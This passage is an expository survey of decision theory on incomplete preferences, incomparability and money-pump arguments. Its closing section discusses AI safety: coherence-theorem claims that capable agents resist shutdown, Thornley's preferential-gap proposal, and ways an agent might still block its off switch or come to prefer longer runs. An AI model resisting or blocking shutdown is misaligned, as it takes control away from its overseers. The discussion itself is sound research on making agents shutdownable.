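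Their second example concerns populations. Suppose a higher quality of life always makes an outcome better in one respect, but a large enough difference in population size makes two outcomes incomparable. Outcomes A and B both have a higher quality of life than C. A has fewer people than C and B has more, by the same number, and this difference is large enough that neither is better than C. A coin toss between A and B has the same expected population as C and guarantees a higher quality of life, so it seems better than C.

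A defender of Negative Dominance can object that both examples rely on evaluating each respect separately and then combining the results. Lederman considers a principle of this kind, *Dimensional Separability*. It says that if a sure bundle is as good as a gamble, the number of marbles in the bundle depends only on the gamble's chances of each number of marbles. He shows that this principle also leads to a conflict with Negative Dominance, without using independence, but he doesn't find the principle well motivated. So the job offer doesn't refute Negative Dominance by itself, but it does explain how someone could reasonably have the preferences that Negative Dominance forbids, which is the kind of explanation Lederman was looking for.

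If Mira can pick either trade herself or keep what she has, Levi's test says she may not keep what she has, because each of her functions, and every weighted average of them, ranks at least one trade above doing so. This makes her preference for the Hard Game less surprising. Lederman finds it implausible that she may not keep what she has when both trades are available, because the test lets her keep it when only one is.

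Negative Dominance may also seem plausible because it resembles a weaker principle. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) suggest *Supervaluational Negative Dominance*. According to this principle, one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some prize of the first is better than some prize of the second, though not necessarily the same prize each time. The Hard Game meets this condition because at least one trade is always better than what Mira has. The first is better if a matchstick is worth more than half a marble, and the second is better if a matchstick is worth less than two marbles.

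This reply works best for people who agree with John Broome that apparent gaps in value are due to vagueness. They can say that the Hard Game is determinately better than what Mira has, although neither trade is. Lederman points out that anyone who thinks the gaps are real can't accept this explanation. But they can still accept Francis and Gustafsson's explanation, which doesn't require any complete ranking of the prizes.

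### An argument for complete rankings

The principles in Mira's case are all consistent with one another if her preferences have no gaps. Tarsney and colleagues use a similar conflict to argue that value has no gaps. Their argument is about which outcomes are better, for a person or overall, rather than which ones an agent prefers.

Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that Artist+ is a slightly better artist's life. A coin toss decides what happens to Ann and Ben:

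| Person | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Artist | Banker | Artist+ | Banker |
| Ben | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

Lottery 2 seems better overall. It gives Ann a better life as an artist with the same probability, and it gives Ben the same chances as Lottery 1. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this judgement *Personal Good*. It applies only if everyone has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. In that case, one lottery is at least as good as the other if, for any given life, it gives everyone at least as high a chance of a life at least that good. It is better if, for some life, it also gives someone a higher chance of a life at least that good. This is a weak version of the Pareto condition for lotteries, because it compares each person's prospects only by stochastic dominance.

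But neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better. This part of the argument needs three further assumptions:

- *Richness*: the ranking covers lotteries like these.
- *Incomparability Transmission*: if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are incomparable for that person, the outcomes are incomparable overall.
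- *Small Improvements*: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for one person and it will still be incomparable with both.

If Ann and Ben are both artists, the outcome differs from each outcome of Lottery 1 in only one person's life, so by Incomparability Transmission it is incomparable with both. By Small Improvements, we can make Ann's or Ben's life slightly better or worse without changing this. The table shows the case where we improve Ann's life, and the other cases are similar. If both are bankers, the outcome is also incomparable with each outcome of Lottery 1. So if we accept all the assumptions, no two lives can be incomparable.

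The argument applies to other kinds of incomparability too. If we replace the banker's life with not existing, the argument rules out the view that adding a person with a certain life can make an outcome incomparable with the original. Some philosophers hold this view to avoid unwelcome conclusions about very large populations. If we replace Ann and Ben with two groups, the argument rules out certain kinds of incomparability between, for example, a higher total of wellbeing and a more equal distribution. Tarsney and colleagues also show that if outcomes are completely ranked, Personal Good and a few other principles extend the ranking to all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

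Giving up the independence axiom doesn't avoid this argument, because the argument doesn't assume it. Anyone who keeps both gaps and Negative Dominance would have to reject Personal Good. Egalitarians may already reject it, since it can rank a slightly better chance for each person above guaranteed equality. But their reason has no obvious connection to incomparability, and we can usually change the example so that the lottery Personal Good ranks higher is at least as equal as the other.

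Completeness doesn't always reconcile the two principles either. Tarsney and colleagues describe a pair of lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes and no upper limit on the number of people. In the first, everyone who might exist has, if they exist, a two-thirds chance of a good life and a one-third chance of an equally bad one. Yet in every outcome, one more person has a bad life than a good one. The second lottery swaps the good and bad lives. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, but total wellbeing is certain to be negative in the first and positive in the second. If we rank outcomes by total wellbeing, Negative Dominance implies that the first lottery is not better. At least one of the principles must therefore have exceptions even when there are no gaps.

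Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural option for people who believe in incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance but keep its weaker, supervaluational version. In the case of Ann and Ben, every complete ranking of the lives either puts the artist's life at least as high as the banker's or puts the banker's higher. Either way, one of Lottery 2's outcomes ranks above both of Lottery 1's, so the weaker principle allows Lottery 2 to be better.

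Lederman regards Mira's puzzle as some, but not strong, evidence that value is complete. We can easily say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, but people disagree about what casino gambles are worth. Their disagreement doesn't cast doubt on how we compare the bundles. Similarly, problems with ranking gambles may have little bearing on whether an artist's life is better than a banker's. Lederman adds that if neither trade is better for Mira, and she knows this, it is hard to see what reason we could give her to form a preference.

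Rejecting Negative Dominance therefore seems to have the fewest drawbacks for someone who accepts gaps. It resolves both Mira's puzzle and the case of Ann and Ben, and the job offer shows why a gamble can be worth taking or avoiding without a preference for any one of its prizes. Giving up independence instead resolves only Mira's puzzle. Someone who does so must still explain why two coin tosses that make no difference to Mira separately should matter when a die picks one of them.

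## Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses in a series of choices

A series of choices between options you can't rank can leave you with something worse than what you started with, even if each choice seems harmless. If this kind of money pump works against everyone with incomplete preferences, then rationality requires complete preferences.

### The pump for cyclic preferences

The original money pump, from 1955, involves preferences that run in a circle. As Gustafsson retells it, a dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A). He could instead offer you an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). You prefer A to B and B to C because the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary. But you prefer C to A because C pays much more. You pay the dean $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20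 to exchange B for A. You now have the contract you started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

The dean's plan works only if you treat each offer as the last. If you know the whole plan, you can see that taking B will lead you to buy back A, leaving you with A and $20 less. You prefer C to that outcome, so you take C and stop there.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defend a pump that also works against people who look ahead. Suppose you have A, and the dean announces three offers. For $20, he will let you keep A and make no further offers. If you refuse, he will offer to exchange A for B at no charge, and if you refuse that too, he will offer to exchange A for C. You can reason backwards from the last offer. You would accept C, since you prefer it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave you with C, and you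 prefer B to C, so you would accept B. This means that refusing to pay would leave you with B, and you prefer A with $20 less to B. So you pay, although you could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

A known weakness of backward reasoning is that it can require you to predict that you would choose rationally at a point you could reach only by choosing irrationally. The dean's new series avoids this problem because, at each stage, backward reasoning leads to a choice that ends the series.

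*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about Gustafsson's book, objects that the standard pump ignores the obvious strategy of looking at the whole series before choosing. This objection doesn't apply to the dean's new series, because there you look at the whole series and still pay. You could avoid paying by resolving to refuse every offer, but you would then have to turn down offers that you prefer to what you would otherwise get.

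### The pump for gaps

Suppose again that you have a preferential gap between a skiing holiday (A) and a beach holiday (B). Let A− be the same skiing holiday, but with you a dollar poorer. You prefer A to A−, but a dollar is too little to give you a preference between A− and B. You hold a voucher for A. Someone offers to exchange it for B and tells you that, if you accept, she will then offer to exchange B for A−. You don't prefer A to B, so you may accept the first offer. You don't prefer B to A−, so you may accept the second. If you accept both, you end up with the skiing voucher you started with and a dollar less.

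Ruth Chang described this pump in 1997. Unlike the dean's offers, it allows a loss but doesn't force one, because you could keep A, or accept B and then stop. It is a poor way to exploit someone, because the exploiter may have only given you B for A and gained nothing.

Gustafsson still thinks this needs explaining. You knew both offers in advance, and anyone who accepts both has clearly gone wrong somewhere, but neither exchange goes against your preferences. If those preferences are rational, it is unclear which exchange was the mistake.

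### Gustafsson's argument from precaution

He answers that it was the exchange of A for B. The argument uses four principles:

- *The Irrationality of Single Sourings*: if you know what offers are coming, it is irrational to make a series of choices that turns down A and then ends with A−.
- *Rational Decomposition*: if a series of choices is irrational, but your beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
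- *Decision-Tree Separability*: only what can still happen matters, as in the money pump for Allais preferences.
- *Future-Choice Independence*: whether a choice is rational now can depend on what you expect to choose later, but not on what you will in fact choose.

Suppose you exchange A for B and then B for A−. This series is irrational, so one of the exchanges must be irrational. The second exchange isn't, because A is no longer available by then and you don't prefer B to A−. So the first exchange was irrational. By Future-Choice Independence, it would have been irrational even if you had then kept B. You should therefore keep A from the start.

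More generally, Gustafsson recommends a rule he calls *precautionary backward induction*. You first work out which results each option could lead to if you made no irrational choices afterwards. You shouldn't choose X over Y if some possible result of X is worse than some possible result of Y, and no possible result of Y is worse than any possible result of X. So you shouldn't exchange A for B, because that could lead to A−, which is worse than A, and keeping A can't lead to anything worse than B or A−.

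This caution protects you from Chang's pump but exposes you to another. Let A−− be the skiing holiday with two dollars less, and B− the beach holiday with one dollar less. You hold A and know that these offers are coming:

| Offer | If you accept | If you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First | You get A− and the offers end | You go on to the second offer |
| Second | You get A−− and the offers end | You go on to the third offer |
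| Third | You get B and the offers end | You go on to the fourth offer |
| Fourth | You get B− | You keep A |

1. At the fourth offer, you have a gap between A and B−, so you might end up with either.
2. At the third offer, refusing could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and it can't lead to anything you prefer to B. Precaution tells you to accept B.
3. At the second offer, your choice is therefore between A−− and B. You have a gap between them, so you might end up with either.
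4. At the first offer, refusing could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and it can't lead to anything you prefer to A−. Precaution tells you to accept A−.

You pay a dollar, although you could have kept A by refusing every offer. Unlike Chang's pump, this one forces the loss on anyone who follows Gustafsson's principles. If your gaps remain when the differences in money are slightly larger, the exploiter can add more rounds at the start and take a large sum.

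The argument also rests on two assumptions about gaps. First, every gap survives some small worsening of at least one of the two options. Gustafsson treats this as part of what distinguishes a gap from indifference. Second, if a gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives some small worsening of the other. This seems reasonable, since whatever makes the options hard to compare should still do so whichever one is made slightly worse.

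He thinks your preferences are complete if you would arrive at a ranking of any two options when you compared them, even if you don't already have an opinion about every pair. Similarly, a calculator doesn't store the sum of every two numbers, but it can work out any sum we ask for. The student who has thought hard about law and music and still can't rank them has incomplete preferences even by this standard.

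Rabinowicz has challenged Rational Decomposition with an agent who is undecided between two complete rankings. One ranking puts B above A and A−, and the other puts both A and A− above B. The first supports exchanging A for B, and the second supports exchanging B for A−. But both rankings put A above A−, so neither supports making both exchanges. The series is therefore irrational, although each exchange has something in its favour. Gustafsson replies that if only the series is irrational, its irrationality doesn't tell the agent what to do at any particular moment, because we never choose a whole series at once. But it seems the irrationality of the series could guide her once she has exchanged A for B, since she can then refuse A− because she gave up A.

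### Policies that avoid the loss

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. If you exchange A for B, you will then refuse A−. You can do this without acting against your preferences, because you don't prefer A− to B.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires you to act against your preferences if your strict preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming, and you can predict your own later choices. Suppose you have turned down A and must now choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. The policy rules out B, so you have to take C. This would go against your preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. You would have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, and you would have kept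 A.

The policy also prevents a loss in Gustafsson's series of four offers. If you refuse B at the third offer, you will refuse B− at the fourth, so you will keep A. If you refuse A− at the first offer, you will refuse A−− at the second. So you know that refusing the first offer will leave you with A or B. Since A− is worse than A and no better than B, you have no reason to accept it.

Chang's pump can also be reversed. You hold A and can exchange it for B, and then exchange B for A+, the skiing holiday with an extra dollar. If you refuse B, the offers end and you keep A. If you accept an exchange only when you prefer the new option, you will refuse B and miss A+. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this as it stands, because when you decide to keep A, you haven't yet turned down A+. We have to extend the policy so that it also rules out settling for something worse than what you could go on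 to get.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson's *caprice rule* is stricter than Thornley's policy. When applied to a set of utility functions, it permits a series of choices only if a single function in the set supports all of them. In Chang's pump, no function in your set supports both exchanging A for B and exchanging B for A−. Such a function would have to rank B at least as high as A, and A− at least as high as B, but every function in the set ranks A above A−. In the mirror image, you have to apply the rule to the whole series. If you consider only the exchange of A for B, a function that ranks A above B supports keeping A, but no function supports ending up with A when you could have A+.

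Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Someone who might make both exchanges in Chang's pump can be unexploitable, since nothing compels her to make them, but she isn't opportunistic. Someone who might keep A in the mirror image isn't opportunistic either. Petersen uses a rule for choice over time to derive conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids any series of actions that would foreseeably leave it worse off. Roughly, the agent compares whole plans at the start, chooses one and keeps to it.

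The table shows where each way of choosing could leave you:

| Way of choosing | Chang's pump | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each exchange separately and avoid only options that are worse | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Never take anything worse than what you have turned down | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Follow the caprice rule for the whole series | A or B | B or A+ |
| Choose a plan whose result is maximal and keep to it | A or B | B or A+ |
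| Follow Gustafsson's precaution | A | B or A+ |

Foresight alone is enough in the mirror-image case, because B and A+ are both acceptable and you can pick either after giving up A. In Chang's pump, you can accept B safely only if you also remember A or keep to a plan.

### Whether the past should matter

Gustafsson objects, as he did to resolute Allais choosers, that missed opportunities are sunk costs. Once you have given up A, he argues, only your preference between B and A− should guide you. He considers whether you could assume that your earlier choice was rational and therefore choose B, since choosing A− would show that it wasn't. But he sees no reason to care, at this point, whether it was.

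Rabinowicz takes a similar view in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He argues that nobody can exploit a person who makes a plan and sticks to it, but that rationality doesn't require people to stick to their plans, because rationality applies to individual actions rather than to a whole course of action.

This objection was more convincing against people with Allais's preferences. To keep to her plan, the Allais chooser had to turn down something she preferred at that moment. You don't prefer A− to B, so you can keep to your plan without doing that. The usual mistake with sunk costs is to give up something better now because of what you have already spent, and you give up nothing better by keeping B. Your preferences don't settle the choice between B and A−, so you have to decide some other way. You could use a coin, a habit or your memory of A, and memory has the advantage of preventing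 a loss.

Gustafsson can accept that following such a policy would be sensible and still deny that rationality requires it. If Decision-Tree Separability is true, you wouldn't be irrational if you broke the policy this once and took A−. The series would then be irrational, and by Rational Decomposition the irrational choice would again be your decision to give up A. He applies this even if you are certain that you will stop at B. But then you can't expect exchanging A for B to do you any harm, and it is hard to see what you need to take precautions against. He acknowledges that the result may seem puzzling and defends it by appealing to separability.

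Anyone who thinks rational preferences can have gaps must therefore reject at least one of the argument's principles. Separability seems the easiest to give up, if we drop it only where the agent's preferences leave the choice open. The past then works as a tie-breaker, never overriding her current preferences.

### Whether the gaps survive

Critics also say that these policies avoid losses only by gradually completing your preferences. Under the caprice rule, each choice can rule out some of your utility functions. If you exchange A for B and know of no further offers, you must then act as if B were at least as good as A. After enough choices, perhaps only one function will be left, and you will behave just like someone who had complete preferences all along.

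This is a fair description of the caprice rule, but it doesn't show that the original preferences were irrational or complete. You could just as well have kept A, and then a different set of utility functions would have remained. The ranking you end up with depends partly on the order in which you receive offers.

Thornley's policy preserves more of the gap than the caprice rule does. Suppose you choose A over B, then accept a surprise offer to swap A for B, then refuse a surprise offer to swap B for A+. No utility function fits all three choices, because it would have to rank A at least as high as B and B at least as high as A+, even though A+ is better than A. The caprice rule therefore forbids the series. Thornley's policy permits it, and you have lost nothing, because B isn't worse than A or A+. The two policies differ in much the same way as Levi's test and maximality do for a single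 choice.

The policy requires some memory. Mira, who can't rank most trades between marbles and matchsticks, might give up three marbles for two matchsticks one day and three matchsticks for two marbles a month later. She would then have one fewer of each than she started with. The policy prevents this only if she treats the trades as part of one series and compares what she would have after the second trade with what she had before the first.

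### Uncertainty about future offers

So far, memory or a plan made for a known series of offers has been enough to avoid losses. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that someone who doesn't know which offers she will get can do better by completing her preferences in advance. Wentworth had earlier claimed that incomplete preferences need not lead to a dominated strategy, and the post explains why he changed his mind.

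Their example has two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza. They have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David trade their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. They won't trade mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects.

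Suppose they have an even chance of getting a mushroom pizza and an offer of anchovy for it, or an anchovy pizza and an offer of pepperoni for it. They can decide in advance how to respond:

| Mushroom for anchovy | Anchovy for pepperoni | What they might eat | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept | Accept | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
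| Accept | Refuse | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse | Accept | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Accepting both offers is better for John and for David than refusing both. They have an even chance of anchovy either way, and accepting replaces their even chance of mushroom with an even chance of pepperoni. So before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which John gives up his objection to anchovy and David gives up his to pepperoni. Their joint preferences are then complete, with sausage at the top, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

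If the offers aren't equally likely, they can randomise. Suppose the offer of pepperoni for anchovy is twice as likely as the offer of anchovy for mushroom. Under a contract to always trade mushroom for anchovy, but trade anchovy for pepperoni only half the time, they still get anchovy two-thirds of the time, and the other third of the time they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is possible whenever one option is better than another and there is a gap between each of them and some third option. They conclude that a system with such preferences has an incentive to complete them, whether it is a group of people or a single agent with several utility functions.

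They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous proof, and list several problems. John and David consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they judge an exchange. They might accept a worse pizza because they could later exchange it for a better one, and the value of holding each pizza would then change as time ran out. The argument also assumes John and David agree about how likely each offer is.

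The main reply is that the veto causes the loss. John and David refuse every exchange that either of them dislikes, but an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to choose this way. Under maximality, she may accept an exchange when she has a gap between the two options. A single agent with both utility functions could therefore accept both offers without signing anything or changing her preferences.

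That reply isn't quite enough, because maximality also permits her to refuse both offers. Remembering what she has turned down doesn't help either, since she gets only one offer and has refused nothing before it. She has to plan in advance for both possible offers instead of picking at random when one comes. If she accepted each exchange with probability one half, her expected utilities would be 2.25 and 1.75, which is worse on both functions than accepting both. *Choosing how to choose* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. If an agent has precise opinions about which decisions she will face, then under certain conditions she should coordinate how she resolves incomparability instead of picking at random from the permissible options. The reasons for coordinating apply to her way of picking as a whole and don't count against any particular option.

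Planning in this way can make her act as if her preferences were complete. In the pizza example, refusing both offers is the only plan that is worse than another. The other three plans are all maximal, and her preferences don't rank them, but each is best on some weighted average of the two functions. Accepting both offers, for instance, is best if David's function has between one-third and two-thirds of the weight. Once she has chosen that plan, she will act like someone with a single utility function somewhere in that range. The more kinds of offers she has to plan for, the narrower the range is likely to be.

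Wentworth and Lorell are right that a careful planner will often act as if her preferences were complete. But she held none of the acceptable rankings before she made her plan, so the plan doesn't reveal a ranking she already had. A rule for choosing between law and music can be useful to her even though it doesn't show which career is better. She also has less reason to plan when she has no precise idea of what she will face, because the theorem in *Choosing how to choose* no longer applies.

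One can even question whether refusing both offers is a loss. The example has the same structure as Hare's two boxes. Whichever pizza arrives, the agent has a preferential gap between what she would eat if she accepted and what she would eat if she refused. Under Bales, Cohen and Handfield's principle, an action is permissible if it never turns out worse, so she may refuse both offers. Stochastic dominance rules this out, because accepting gives her the same chance of anchovy and replaces mushroom with pepperoni. Anyone who would insist on taking the right-hand box in Hare's example should agree with Wentworth and Lorell that she ought to plan.

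### The dispute about artificial agents

Thornley's paper is mainly about a claim common in discussions of AI safety, that *coherence theorems* prove an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers who make this claim infer that highly capable artificial agents will maximise expected utility, and often add that such agents will seek power and resist being shut down.

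According to Thornley, no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms with utility functions but don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Under the Complete Class Theorem, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are above zero for every possible circumstance, but the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pump arguments link preferences to losses, but they depend on premises that could be false, such as Decision-Tree Separability.

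The gap in the argument for completeness also affects Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, because all three assume completeness. The first two are money pumps, while he says the argument for continuity is only almost one. He had already argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the pump for transitivity fails if incomplete preferences are rationally permissible. His argument against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness, so the gap doesn't affect it.

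Some critics reply that decision theory describes an agent's behaviour, not what goes on inside it. If an agent with gaps in its preferences never suffers a loss because it remembers what it has turned down, an observer might describe it as maximising a utility function. The three surprise offers of A, B and A+ show that this isn't always possible. Such a description is more plausible for an agent that plans in advance for everything it might face. But that claim is much weaker than the one Thornley criticises, since the agent's preferences may allow many different plans and so many different utility functions.

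Gustafsson asks whether incomplete preferences are irrational, while Thornley asks whether we should expect advanced artificial agents to have complete preferences. If an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses by following a simple policy that never conflicts with them, the threat of losses gives us little reason to expect advanced agents to have complete preferences. This holds even if Gustafsson is right that no rule of rationality requires the policy.

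The dispute matters to Thornley because he has proposed using preferential gaps to keep artificial agents from resisting shutdown. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but a gap between any longer run and any shorter one, so it would try to do well however long it ran and have no preference about when people switched it off. Unlike the proposal to give obedience lexical priority, this doesn't require the agent to value obedience. A gap alone is not enough, because maximality would permit the agent either to leave the off switch alone or to use a few resources to block it, since some of its utility functions might rank longer runs much higher. The agent also needs a rule against using resources to make one length of run more likely than another. Wentworth and Lorell object that if agents tend to complete their preferences, the gap may not last, and the agent could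 end up preferring longer runs. Petersen's rule is meant to keep an agent capable while leaving it willing to shut down as time passes. One criticism is that an agent that chooses a plan at the start may decide then how long to run, and if its plan assumes that people won't press the switch, keeping to the plan could give it a reason to stop them from pressing it.
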